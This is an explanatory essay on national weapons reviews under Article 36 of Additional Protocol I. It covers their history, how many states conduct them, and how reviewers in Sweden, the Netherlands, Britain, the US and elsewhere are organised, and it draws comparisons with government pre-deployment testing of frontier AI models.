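# What national weapons reviews show about government testing of frontier AI

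## What weapons reviews and government AI assessments are

A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon, or of a new means or method of warfare, before its armed forces use it. Lawyers also call it an Article 36 review, after the article of a 1977 treaty that makes the examination a duty. Governments have recently begun similar work on artificial intelligence. State bodies in the United States and Britain test the most capable AI models, in some cases before their developers release them. Weapons reviews are decades older, and governments that test AI models can learn from their record, most directly about how many qualified people the work takes, how free reviewers are to contradict the officials who want the weapon, and how much reviewers tell anyone else.

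### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 is part of Additional Protocol I, which states negotiated in the 1970s to supplement the Geneva Conventions of 1949. These treaties are part of international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict), which limits how the parties to a war may fight. Article 36 applies to any new weapon, and to any new means or method of warfare, during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international rule that binds that state. The article is a single sentence, and its drafters did not specify who should make the determination or on what evidence.

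The four nouns cover the whole process of getting a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, explains how to apply them in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006). A state that makes its own weapons should review a design at the concept stage and again as engineers build and test prototypes, and should finish before it signs a production contract. A state that buys a weapon should finish its review before it signs the purchase agreement. It must do so even for an off-the-shelf product, and the ICRC adds that it cannot rely on another state's evaluation. An army that modifies a weapon in the field should also review the change as early as it can. Part of the reason for reviewing early is financial, since procurement can take years and a weapon found to be illegal at the end of it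 is useless.

"New" means new to the state concerned, so a rifle that one army has carried for decades is new when another state buys it. In *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, McClelland (2003), the British Army lawyer who then reviewed all land equipment for the armed forces, explained how this applies to upgrades. An upgrade that alters what a weapon can do may well make it new, but one that only makes it lighter does not. The duty does not cover weapons already in service when a state ratifies the Protocol.

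It is harder to say which objects count, because the Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". A weapon, the easy case, has an offensive capability that soldiers can apply to an enemy combatant or a military object. Means of warfare are equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects the ability to attack, such as the mine-clearing vehicle McClelland gives as an example. On this reading, software that analyses target data and proposes a target profile is also a means of warfare, since it forms part of the targeting decision, but software that only passes data along or plots unit positions on a map is not. A method of warfare is how forces use a weapon.

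States differ on what counts as a weapon. Australia's 2005 instruction, which the ICRC quotes, includes targeting devices. By 2001, a US Defense Department working group had proposed limiting the term "weapon systems" to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which would seem to exclude much targeting software.

The ICRC and McClelland also disagree about tactics. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider military doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), because it holds that nobody can judge a weapon apart from its use. McClelland leaves tactics and rules of engagement out of the review, because commanders write such rules for a particular operation and a reviewer cannot anticipate them. The two positions are closer in practice than they look, because McClelland still wants reviewers to study the "concept of use", the declared plan for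 how commanders will use the weapon, and accepts that they may comment on future rules of engagement.

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that researchers know of reviews in only a small minority of them. The United States and Israel are not parties but review weapons anyway. The ICRC thinks the law requires them to, because every state must ensure respect for humanitarian law. The US government says that it reviews weapons as a matter of policy and that Article 36 does not reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Buchan argues that the general duty to ensure respect does require a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but that it does not extend to the earlier stages of study and development or to rules outside humanitarian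 law.

### Where the duty came from

Histories of weapons review usually begin with a declaration signed in St Petersburg in 1868. Five years earlier, Russian military authorities had invented a bullet that exploded on contact with a hard surface, for use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 they had a version that exploded on contact with soft targets such as a human body. The Russian government did not want any country, including Russia, to use it, and proposed an international ban. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* banned explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes in wars among its parties. The parties also reserved the right to reach a further understanding whenever someone drew up "a precise proposition" in view of future improvements in armaments.

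Buchan counts that last clause as an early obligation to review weapons. This seems generous, because the clause provides for later negotiation among governments and does not require any government to examine its own arsenal. The 1868 wording supports the conclusion of Jevglevskaja (2021), who in *Legal Review of New Weapons* compared Article 36 with 13 earlier international instruments on weapons and found that none of their mechanisms resembled it.

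Article 36 more likely grew out of domestic rules. Jevglevskaja points to German military rules, in force since 1961, that required developers to keep new weapons within existing law, and names Germany and the United Kingdom as the main states behind the article. The conference records contain no unequivocal evidence of the two states' motives, so this account is a reconstruction. The ICRC notes that Sweden and the United States had both set up formal review mechanisms as early as 1974, three years before the Protocol.

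When states met in Geneva from 1974 to 1977 to write the Protocol, much of the argument was about particular weapons: incendiaries, mines, booby traps, small-calibre bullets, and munitions whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Government experts held two conferences on such weapons, at Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976. According to the Soviet delegate, by the final session states had reached some agreement only on undetectable fragments and on mines and booby traps.

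To carry on this work, Mexico proposed a standing committee of 31 states in draft Article 86 bis. The committee would recommend which conventional weapons governments should ban or restrict, and when to hold treaty conferences on them. The *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978), published by the Federal Political Department of Switzerland, the host country, include the debate of 31 May 1977. Most of the support came from developing countries. The Mexican delegate said that there had been more than a hundred armed conflicts since 1945, all of them in developing countries.

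The major military powers of both Cold War blocs opposed the article. The French delegate said that it would confuse humanitarian law with disarmament, and that France would not consider itself bound by it. The British delegate objected that the committee's criteria left out military and political considerations, and that there was no guarantee the committee would have the technical expertise it needed. The vote was 59 in favour and 32 against, with 10 abstentions, just short of the two-thirds majority required.

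McClelland recalls much discussion at the conference of a central agency that would itself conduct Article 36 reviews. The committee that delegates voted on that day would instead have recommended restrictions on types of weapon, and no state would have had to submit a new design to it. McClelland's argument against an international reviewer still helps explain why states review their own weapons. A reviewer needs to know exactly what a weapon can and cannot do, which is the information that armed forces guard most closely. McClelland writes that disclosing this to an international agency "simply will not happen". The dispute over particular weapons moved to a separate conference, which produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980. The Protocol kept Article 36, under which each state judges its own weapons.

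### Unlawful always, or only in some uses

Some weapons fail a review no matter how the state plans to use them. Poison is the standard example, and another is any weapon so imprecise that it would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage. The ICRC holds that if a reviewer finds that the law prohibits a weapon outright, the state should, as a matter of law, stop developing or buying it.

For most weapons, lawfulness depends on how they are used. A bomb with a very wide blast may be lawful against troops in open country but unlawful against a single military target in a crowded town. The words "in some or all circumstances" cover such cases. A reviewer can give conditional approval, which means forces may use the weapon only within stated limits. The military then writes those limits into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. The ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons*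 lists the possible results as approval, a halt, changes to the weapon, and restrictions on its use.

A reviewer only has to consider a weapon's normal or expected use. Soldiers can misuse almost any weapon in a way that breaks the law, and the ICRC does not expect a state to foresee every abuse.

### Government AI assessments

In a government AI assessment, a state body examines a frontier AI model before or after its release. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the developer is the company that builds the model. The part of the assessment done before release is called the pre-deployment test. The two bodies most relevant here are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their work is mainly technical. Testers give a model tasks and measure how well it does,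 looking for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems.

Buchan writes about AI and Article 36, but discusses weapons that use AI rather than government tests of general-purpose models. The comparison between weapons reviewers and AI testers is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how similar their situations are.

Weapons reviews and government AI assessments both have to judge a dangerous technology before anyone has put it to real use, so the best evidence of harm does not yet exist. Both also depend on the maker for much of their information. The ICRC tells a state buying a weapon to obtain all relevant data from the vendor before the purchase, but to form its own view of whether the weapon is lawful. McClelland warns that manufacturers emphasize a weapon's good points in their documents and may make impressive claims about its accuracy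 or even its legality, which the state must check for itself. A state that buys from abroad may also see fewer scientific reports than one that developed the weapon, because the seller is protecting intellectual property or national security.

An AI developer likewise knows its product better than the tester does and has a commercial interest in a good result. With AI, however, even the developer cannot always explain why a neural network acts as it does, as Buchan notes.

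States party to the Protocol must share their review procedures with one another, but the ICRC accepts that they need not publish their findings. McClelland doubts that a censored version would be useful, since outsiders could not tell from it how rigorous the review had been. AI testers face a similar problem, because a precise account of what a model can do might expose the developer's trade secrets or help someone misuse the model.

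The comparison is weaker when it comes to who is buying. A state normally reviews a weapon it intends to acquire, and can decline to buy it if the reviewers object. AI developers release their models to the public, and their plans do not usually depend on a government purchase.

Weapons reviewers and AI testers also answer different questions. A weapons reviewer applies law to facts and reaches a legal conclusion, even where the facts are uncertain, while an AI tester estimates a risk and has no counterpart to the Protocol that sets how much risk is too much. They also differ in how they treat misuse. A weapons reviewer may consider only the normal or expected use, but a general-purpose model has no single normal use, and a large part of the tester's job is to find out what a malicious stranger could do with it.

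Finally, AI models change faster than weapons. McClelland wrote that acquiring a weapon takes years and that some systems stay in service for more than 15 or 20 years, but still wanted a new review at each key decision. Developers update or replace their models within months, and they can alter a model after release without a purchase decision that would trigger another review. Reviewers treat a weapon as new once a modification changes its function. Governments could adopt the same rule for AI models, but they would need a way to tell which updates matter to avoid testing continuously.

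## How many states review new weapons

Article 36 binds more than 170 states, but researchers can name only about 20 that review new weapons. In 2021 Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, put the number of parties at 174 and found "at least twenty" states that have a review process or have officially said that they do. Two of the twenty, the United States and Israel, are not parties to the Protocol, which leaves 18 of the 174 parties, or about 10%.

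### Where the usual figure comes from

The more widely cited figure, "fewer than 20", dates from 2019 or earlier. Buchan still uses it in 2026, citing Patrick Griffiths's *Keeping up with conflict*, published in July 2019 on the Australian commentary site The Strategist. Griffiths does not list the countries. Three months earlier, Netta Goussac had used the same number for a narrower count in *Safety Net or Tangled Web*, a post for the ICRC. Goussac wrote that more than 100 states had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year, and that fewer than 20 of them were known to have a formal review mechanism. Jevglevskaja traces similar estimates, of 15 to 20 states, to statements made between 2016 and 2019.

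A state can review weapons without a formal mechanism, as Canada says it does. In 2016 Blaise Cathcart, then the Canadian forces' Judge Advocate General (their senior lawyer), told a round table in Sanremo, Italy, that Canada fully complied with Article 36 and had reviewed weapons for a number of years. Canada had also promised the ICRC that it would formalise the process but had not yet done so (proceedings in International Institute of Humanitarian Law, *Weapons and international rule of law*, 2022). Canada would be counted under Griffiths's wording but not under Goussac's.

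Older counts have the same problem. *New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002) named nine countries with review procedures. In 2006 the ICRC reported that nine states had confirmed to it that they had a review mechanism. Canada and Denmark appear only on the 2002 list, and France and the United Kingdom only on the 2006 one. McClelland was already reviewing the British army's equipment in 2003, so the United Kingdom's reviews predate the 2006 list. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group that shares the treaty article's name, put the number of known national review processes at "less than thirty".

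| Year | Source | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Daoust and colleagues | 9 | Countries named as having review mechanisms or procedures |
| 2006 | ICRC, as reported by Jevglevskaja | 9 | States that had confirmed a mechanism to the ICRC |
| 2016 | Article 36 | Fewer than 30 | Known national review processes |
| April 2019 | ICRC | Fewer than 20 | Known formal mechanisms |
| July 2019 | The Strategist | Fewer than 20 | Countries known to conduct reviews |
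| 2021 | Jevglevskaja | At least 20 | States with a process, or official confirmation of one |

The totals in this table depend on the definition used and on how hard each researcher looked, so they should not be read as showing growth. Later sources also repeat old lists. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), a series from the US military academy at West Point, gave nine examples of states with formal mechanisms, the same nine that Daoust and colleagues had named 21 years earlier.

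The share of states that review new weapons also depends on which states are counted. A state that neither makes nor buys weapons in a given year has nothing to review. Goussac counts 100 or more states that made or bought weapons, and the states known to conduct reviews equal just under 20% of that number, which is still low.

### How researchers gathered the evidence

Nearly everything outsiders know about weapons reviews comes from the governments that carry them out. The Danish Red Cross published an early survey at the turn of 2001, and Daoust and colleagues, one of whom worked for the Danish Red Cross, reused its material the following year. They described the four countries that had supplied information (Australia, Norway, Sweden and the United States). Their account of Australia came mainly from a background paper by Tim McCormack, a law professor in Melbourne. They noted that no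 comprehensive record of state practice existed.

*SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) has the fullest set of descriptions. It contains nine country entries, based on national authorities' replies to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Seven are European (Britain, Sweden, Norway, Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands), and the other two cover the United States and New Zealand. One stated purpose of the project was to give states an opportunity to "manifest their commitment" to international law. That is a reasonable way to get ministries to answer, but it attracts those with something good to report.

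A list of states that review new weapons can hide differences in how they do it. Germany appears in both the 2002 and the 2006 counts, but its defence ministry set up a permanent steering group for reviews only in March 2015, and issued the regulation describing that group in June 2016. Earlier reviews "used a different format", which the German entry does not describe. A reader of the older lists would have assumed that Germany's reviews were much like those of Sweden, which had had a standing body since 1974.

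Jevglevskaja's total of twenty states rests on uneven evidence. Nine are the states on the ICRC's 2006 list. Jevglevskaja interviewed the reviewing authorities of four more: Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland. The remaining seven had made statements in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Argentina, Denmark and Mexico indicated during discussions of unexploded munitions that they respected Article 36. During the later talks on autonomous weapons, Russia, Italy and Finland asserted that they complied with it, and Israel described its approach in 2016. Denmark has since published its national regulation, in May 2018. For the other six, the main evidence is the government's own statement at a diplomatic meeting, where such statements are not checked.

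Self-reporting therefore biases the count in both directions. It leaves out states that review weapons quietly or informally, and it includes states that may have a procedure on paper but seldom use it. It is hard to say which error is larger. The surveys are more reliable on how a procedure is supposed to work than on whether officials follow it, and the 2017 descriptions are now nine years old.

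Thirteen of Jevglevskaja's twenty states are in Europe, counting Russia. The others are Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and the United States. The list includes no states from Africa or from East, South or South-East Asia. Griffiths likewise found only Australia and New Zealand on record as reviewing new weapons in the Asia-Pacific region. The ICRC has tried to get more states to conduct reviews, and in late 2018 it brought representatives of 13 countries to Australia for a three-day seminar on Article 36.

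### The United States, Israel and the large powers

The United States is among the best-documented reviewers, although it signed the Protocol without ratifying it. Israel did not sign and did not publicly present its approach until 2016. That year, its delegate called legal review "the best instrument for a State" for ensuring it uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not say that the law required such reviews.

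Much less is known about Russia, China, India and France. Russia is a party to the Protocol. According to the organisation Article 36, it was one of six states that briefly outlined their procedures in the 2015 talks on autonomous weapons. It asserted its compliance again in a 2019 working paper. Both accounts come from the Russian government itself. China is also a party, but Jevglevskaja does not count it among the states that conduct reviews. Chinese delegates, like Brazil's, have doubted that reviews are useful for autonomous weapons, but this does not show whether China reviews other weapons. India is not a party, and Jevglevskaja places it among the states sceptical of the Protocol's Article 36 reviews in general.

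By 2006, France had confirmed to the ICRC that it had a mechanism for reviewing new weapons. It also sent participants to a SIPRI seminar in September 2015, as did Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) reports that the seminar ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. SIPRI's 2017 compendium has no entry for France or Australia. Other sources describe Australia's reviews in detail, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a state does not review new weapons.

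### Whether custom binds the other states

Jevglevskaja lists 22 states that the Protocol does not bind, including India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. For them it matters whether the duty to review has become customary law. A rule becomes customary law when states follow it widely and consistently and believe that the law requires them to, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.

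When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose conduct could show that a rule in the treaty also exists independently of it. Buchan calls this the Baxter paradox, after the lawyer Richard Baxter, who described it in 1970. International courts have sometimes avoided the problem by treating "very widespread and representative participation" in a treaty as itself evidence of customary law. The argument is stronger when successive treaties contain the same rule. On this view, more than 170 parties and a series of treaties from the St Petersburg declaration of 1868 to the Protocol of 1977 would be enough to show that the rule is customary law.

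Buchan objects to that argument because most parties to the treaty probably do not do what Article 36 requires, so the number of ratifications overstates how many states review new weapons. Buchan also argues that the conduct of states outside the treaty deserves particular weight, but the only two known to review new weapons, the United States and Israel, do not say that customary law obliges them to. In its reply to SIPRI, the United States called reviews "a best practice". The 1868 declaration is also weak support for the argument, since it provided only for later negotiation.

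Some lawyers defend a customary duty narrower than Article 36. In support, the Lieber Institute cites William Boothby, who wrote a standard book on weapons law, and a manual on air and missile warfare. Jevglevskaja rejects this narrower duty too. *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law*, a chapter of the 2021 book, looks for "extensive and virtually uniform" practice that states follow as a matter of law. It finds no such practice for review at the earliest stage of acquisition or before fielding.

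The evidence so far favors Jevglevskaja's position. Reviews that a government keeps to itself do little to support the other side, because nobody can cite them as practice or tell whether the government thought the law required them. Buchan's own argument, from the general duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, holds up better. It depends on what the words of Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions mean, so a low number of reviewing states does not refute it.

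### Why so few states review

The surveys questioned only governments that review weapons, so explanations of why others don't are conjecture. Daoust and colleagues offer theirs only as possibilities. None of these writers discusses government tests of frontier AI, so any lesson for such tests is an inference.

Some states have few weapons to review, which explains part of the gap but not most of it, since more than 100 states made or bought weapons in a single year. By contrast, only a handful of countries have frontier AI developers. If every state had a duty to test frontier models, the compliance rate would be very low, but it would be a poor measure of safety. The important question would be whether the few governments with a frontier developer on their territory were testing.

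Many states that buy weapons probably rely on their suppliers' tests or reviews. A paper in IIHL's proceedings suggests that some states think they can depend on the manufacturer's tests or on a review by the country that sold them the weapon. The paper calls this disputable, because two states may have different treaty obligations or read the same obligation differently. This objection is weaker for AI, because whether a model can help someone break into a computer network is a question of fact, and a careful test in one country should be informative in another. Each government would still have to decide how much of that risk to accept. A government relying on another's tests would also need to see the results, since a statement that the model had passed would not be enough.

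A shortage of money and expertise is a plausible reason why some poorer states don't review new weapons. Griffiths notes that collecting evidence on a weapon's performance and its effects on health and the environment can take considerable resources, and that the cost rises as weapons become more sophisticated. Boulanin makes the same point about autonomous weapons, and sees it as a strong reason for states to share information and testing costs. But the legal minimum is modest. Article 36 does not require a committee, and Buchan thinks a single defence official could do the work with enough legal knowledge and access to technical experts. New Zealand runs reviews, so a lack of lawyers cannot excuse a mid-sized country with a large arms budget from doing the same. Shortages would probably limit AI testing more, because it requires engineers and computing power as well as legal or policy staff.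 Many governments could not carry out a duty to test AI without a budget or some way of pooling the work.

Secrecy also lowers the count, by hiding reviews that do take place. Daoust and colleagues thought some states might be reviewing weapons informally, leaving no written record for outsiders to find, and Canada later turned out to be doing something close to this. Governments could avoid the same uncertainty about AI testing by disclosing that a test took place, who did it and when, even if they withhold the findings.

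Ignorance of Article 36 may once have kept some states from reviewing new weapons. Daoust and colleagues suggested in 2002 that the article was not widely known, but that is hard to believe of diplomats now. Jevglevskaja attended a week of UN talks on autonomous weapons in March 2019 and heard delegates invoke it so often that a newcomer might have assumed most of their countries conscientiously applied it.

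The remaining explanation is that states face no penalty for not reviewing their weapons. Nobody outside a state checks whether it does, and the Protocol sets no consequence for failing to. The second, third and fourth review conferences of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, from 2001 onwards, all urged states to conduct reviews, with no visible effect on the number that do. But the lack of a penalty cannot explain why some states do review. Sweden and the United States both began before the Protocol existed, and according to Daoust and colleagues both were reacting to the Vietnam War. The United States and Israel continue to review weapons without a treaty obligation. Most governments that review seem to have had their own reasons to, and the treaty probably did not persuade many others.

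A one-sentence duty to test AI, without enforcement, would probably work no better than the duty to review weapons, with already worried governments testing and others expressing support at conferences without doing so. The organisation Article 36 and a Harvard Law School clinic have looked for better models in British and EU rules on medicines, pesticides and nuclear power. In their early findings, they favoured independent bodies to enforce compliance, clear political responsibility for the result, and a fresh review whenever new evidence of harm appears.

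## Who conducts the reviews and whom they answer to

Most people who review new weapons work for the defence ministry that wants to buy them, though Sweden is the clearest exception. Article 36 does not specify who should conduct reviews, so states have assigned them to committees, legal offices and, in New Zealand, the director of the defence force's legal services.

The table below covers ten countries. Except for Australia, the entries are based mainly on what governments told Boulanin and Verbruggen in 2017, and details may have changed since. A dash means the government's account does not settle the point.

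| Country | Set up | Who reviews | Who appoints them | Do findings bind? | Who can overrule | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2005 or earlier | Defence Legal, the department's legal service | – | – | – | – |
| Belgium | 2002 | Commission of six from the defence ministry, including a doctor | Ministry's legal head picks the chair; medical chief picks the doctor | No, but they usually prevail | Chief of Defence | –; new information can reopen a case |
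| Germany | 2015, replacing an earlier format | Steering group from the ministry's directorates, under its international law branch | – | Yes, unless someone overrules them | – | – |
| Netherlands | 1978, re-established 2007 | Commission of six senior officials and officers, with a working group | Members sit by virtue of their posts | No; the minister's decision binds | Minister of Defence | No formal appeal |
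| New Zealand | – | Director of Defence Legal Services | – | Yes | Nobody named | None |
| Norway | 1994; present committee 2003 | Committee drawn from five defence bodies, under a ministry legal section | – | No, but they carry weight | Minister, government or Chief of Defence | – |
| Sweden | 1974 | Delegation of legal, medical, military and technical experts | Government | No | Government | To the government |
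| Switzerland | 2007 | Law of Armed Conflict Section of the ministry | – | A purchase needs a positive finding | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 1998 | Three service lawyers | – | They take the form of legal advice | – | – |
| United States | 1974 | Authorised lawyers in each military department | President appoints the chief lawyers | A purchase must meet the legal requirements | – | – |

Australia's row has the most gaps. The Australian Department of Defence requires staff to involve Defence Legal at every formal decision point when they study, develop or buy a new or materially modified weapon. The weapon needs a legal review before it enters service. The department leaves the details to a separate guide.

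Five of the ten countries use a committee, and the other five leave the finding to lawyers. The difference between binding and advisory findings is less clear than the table suggests. A German assessment is binding until someone overrules it, and a Swiss one is a condition of purchase. Belgian and Norwegian findings are advisory. Officials in both countries told Boulanin and Verbruggen that these findings usually prevail or carry significant weight, but neither government gave figures.

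A reviewing body's power also depends on who can start a review. Norway's committee can take up a matter on its own initiative. In Belgium, the head of the ministry's legal department receives each request first and passes it to the commission only if the object is a weapon, means or method of warfare. This saves the commission time, but it also lets one official decide that no review will take place.

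### Sweden's delegation outside the ministry

The Delegation for International Law Monitoring of Arms Projects conducts Sweden's weapons reviews. The government chooses its members, but the delegation has a status equivalent to that of a government authority and is not part of the government itself. Its members are experts in international and Swedish law, medicine, military affairs and arms technology. As of 2017, it carried out two or three reviews a year and reported to the government annually.

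Under a 2007 ordinance, government agencies must tell the delegation about every weapon project they have. These agencies include the armed forces, the Defence Research Agency and the Defence Materiel Administration, which buys the forces' equipment. The delegation's remit also includes the police and the coast guard. According to the Government of Sweden's *Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects*, the remit covers studies, development, purchases and modifications to existing weapons.

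The delegation either approves a project or declines to. If a project does not comply with the law, the delegation must encourage the agency to fix it, for example by changing the design or limiting how forces may use the weapon. Neither its decisions nor its recommendations bind the agency, which may also appeal to the government.

It is odd that an agency can appeal a decision it doesn't have to obey. The most likely explanation is that a refusal is hard to ignore in practice, and that an agency would want ministers' support before going ahead. This is a guess, because Boulanin and Verbruggen give no example of an agency appealing or defying the delegation's decision.

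The delegation's independence is limited in practice because its arms technology experts work for the Defence Materiel Administration, which buys the weapons, and the Defence Research Agency. Sweden may be too small to have many other people who know enough to advise on the most technical questions.

### The Dutch committee under the Chief of Defence

The Netherlands separates investigation, advice and decision. A working group chaired by the deputy director of legal affairs investigates, with representatives from nine other parts of the ministry and armed forces, including the army, navy, air force and military police. The group sends a draft opinion to the Advisory Commission on International Law and Conventional Weapons Use. Once approved, the opinion goes to the Minister of Defence, whose decision binds the armed forces.

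The Chief of Defence, the country's most senior officer, chairs the commission, and the director of legal affairs is deputy chair. The other members are the principal director of policy, the director of the Defence Materiel Organization, the chief medical authority and the head of the working group, who acts as secretary. The commission includes the commander whose forces will use the weapon and the head of the organisation that buys it.

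Both the working group and the commission decide by consensus, so the buyer's representative can block a negative opinion, but the director of legal affairs can also block a positive one. A greater weakness may be that consensus hides disagreement from the minister, who receives a single agreed text. Belgium handles this better by having its commission set out the differing opinions when it cannot reach a unanimous decision. The head of the legal department then adds a view before the file goes to the Chief of Defence.

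The Dutch system has an advantage over Sweden's. When the minister approves a weapon with conditions, the conditions go into operating instructions or into directives from the Chief of Defence, who chairs the commission and has already agreed to them. Commanders are more likely to enforce a restriction they helped to write than one that came from outside. The commission can also revise its opinions, and it modified one extensively in 2015.

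The Dutch decision depends on general policy and possible bad publicity as well as the law, so the minister may refuse a lawful weapon that would embarrass the government. An outsider who learned of a refusal therefore could not tell whether the law was the reason.

### Britain's three service lawyers

In 2016, Britain had three lawyers reviewing weapons, one each from the navy, army and air force, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*. They worked at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a ministry think tank in Shrivenham, on behalf of the ministry's central legal services. Earlier reviewers had worked inside the ministry itself.

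The centre was then part of Joint Forces Command, which the ministry calls "completely independent" of the single-service chains of command. While posted there, an army lawyer reviewing a new army missile did not answer to the generals who wanted it. The lawyers were also barristers or solicitors with current practising certificates, so they had professional duties beyond their military ones.

One lawyer follows a new technology through its development and writes the review. The draft then goes to the procurement team, mainly to confirm that the lawyer has understood the system. A second lawyer from the first lawyer's team checks and signs the advice, a step the ministry had recently made formal. Because that team has only three people, the second signatory is always a close colleague. This second check is a good way to catch mistakes, but it is less likely to expose an assumption that the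 whole office shares.

The lawyers normally serve for three years, and the senior post rotates among the services. Short postings make it harder for a reviewer to grow too close to a procurement team. But many weapons take longer than three years to develop, so the lawyer who reviews a design may have left before the weapon enters service. Reviewers presumably return to their own service's legal branch, which has a say in their next job, and this makes them somewhat less independent of the services.

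Three lawyers is a small team to review a major military power's equipment, especially as Britain also reviews sights, laser designators, data links and targeting software. The ministry does not say how many reviews the team completes each year, so it is hard to tell whether three are enough.

### American lawyers in each military department

In the United States, each military department organises its own legal reviews of new weapons, which Department of Defense policy has required since 1974. American military lawyers were advising on the legality of new weapons long before then. In its reply to SIPRI, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) cites a First World War opinion from the Army's Judge Advocate General that newly designed armour-piercing ammunition was lawful. Pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared how the Germans would treat them if they were captured.

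The U.S. Army, Navy and Air Force each have a Judge Advocate General, the service's most senior uniformed lawyer. Service rules make these officers responsible for weapons reviews, which their staff normally carry out. The Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), which replaced the Army's 1979 rules, assigns reviews to the National Security Law Division in the Judge Advocate General's office, or to another office the Judge Advocate General designates. The regulation also covers cyber weapons.

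Each department also has a general counsel, its chief civilian lawyer, who is a political appointee. Department-wide policy has gradually made it easier to assign reviews to these civilian lawyers. The 1974 instruction assigned reviews to the Judge Advocates General. By 1996 the policy allowed either the general counsel or the Judge Advocate General to conduct them, and from 2003 it required only "an attorney authorized to conduct such legal reviews".

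The Air Force already divided the work in a 2011 instruction. The general counsel reviewed weapons in Special Access Programs, which have stricter secrecy rules than other classified projects, and consulted the Judge Advocate General as appropriate. The most secret weapons therefore went to the lawyer closest to the political leadership. The Defense Department said in 2017 that it was revising the Air Force's rules, so this division may have changed.

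American reviewers have considerable power to stop a purchase but little power to limit how forces use a weapon. A department may buy only weapons that meet the legal requirements. McClelland wrote in 2003 that reviewers in some countries had an effective veto, citing a paper by W. Hays Parks, a lawyer in the office of the US Army's Judge Advocate General. However, an American reviewer acting alone generally cannot attach conditions to an approval. The reviewer can recommend training or rules of engagement, but other officials decide whether to issue them. In the Netherlands, conditions attached to an approval bind the armed forces once the minister accepts them.

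Each department must also get its own review of a weapon, even if another department has already cleared it. In practice, the lawyers share reviews and often ask colleagues in other departments to agree with their opinions. Separate reviews duplicate some work but give lawyers more than one chance to object to a doubtful weapon.

### Four kinds of independence

Calling a reviewing body independent is not very informative without saying whom it is independent of. A reviewer can be independent of the buyer (the office that wants the weapon), of the military chain of command, of the manufacturer, or of ministers. The ratings below are judgements based on the rules described above.

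| Country | From the buyer | From the chain of command | From the manufacturer | From ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Mostly, though the buyer supplies experts | Yes | Yes, but it relies on documents from the requesting agency | Partly; ministers choose members and hear appeals |
| Netherlands | No; the buyer has a seat | No; the top commander presides | Yes, and it can ask for outside tests | No; the minister decides |
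| United Kingdom | Mostly; the buyer checks only the facts | From each service, but not from the military as a whole | Yes, and the ministry can run its own tests | Unclear |
| United States | Partly; reviewer and buyer share a department head | No, though the law protects the advice | Yes, with military test agencies | Weak; the president appoints the chief lawyers |
| New Zealand | Partly; the reviewer belongs to the force that gets the weapon | No | Yes, but suppliers provide support | On paper, yes |

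No country in the table gives the manufacturer a seat, but all of them use the manufacturer's information, so the reviewers' independence depends on whether they can check it. The Dutch commission never accepts a private company's assurance that its product is legal. It may rely on a foreign government's assessment if that government will back it up or has a good record. Sweden's delegation is well protected from outside pressure, but it relies on the requesting agency to make sure the right tests have been done. The delegation can ask for more information if the results look unscientific or are hard to interpret.

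Sweden has the most independent reviewers of the five, but they cannot stop a weapon. In New Zealand, a weapon that fails the review may not enter service and there is no appeal, but the official who decides works inside the defence force. That official's authority comes from orders that the Chief of Defence Force issues and could presumably change.

This is probably because a government takes a larger risk when it lets an outside body block a weapon than when it lets a subordinate do so. But reviewers inside the ministry don't always get more power, since Belgium's and Norway's committees are also internal and can only advise.

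Either arrangement should work in a ministry that wants to obey the law, but the difference would matter when ministers badly want a weapon of doubtful legality. New Zealand's director would then have to resist superiors, possibly in private, while Swedish ministers would have to act against a recorded finding from people outside their ministry. The Swedish arrangement seems safer if the finding is in writing and someone outside the ministry can learn of it, but New Zealand's is safer if nobody outside would ever know.

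In AI testing, the closest equivalent to the weapons buyer may be a ministry that wants its country's developers to prosper. Placing testers inside such a ministry would resemble the Dutch arrangement more than the Swedish one.

### Committees and single reviewers

McClelland's case for committees is that they bring experts from several fields together to assess a weapon. However, their senior members can rarely meet. If the committee needs more evidence, the purchase may have to wait a long time for its next meeting. A single reviewer can call an expert whenever a question comes up, but may fall behind if there are too many weapons to review.

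National rules support the point about meetings. Norway's committee is required to meet only twice a year, though it can meet more often. In Belgium, legal advisers may assess a weapon without the commission if it cannot convene in time, for example when troops abroad need to borrow ammunition from another state's forces. In such urgent cases, Belgium's committee system becomes a single-reviewer system. The Dutch have a fast track for urgent requests, and their working group leaves less for senior officials to do. British lawyers can give urgent advice orally and write it up later.

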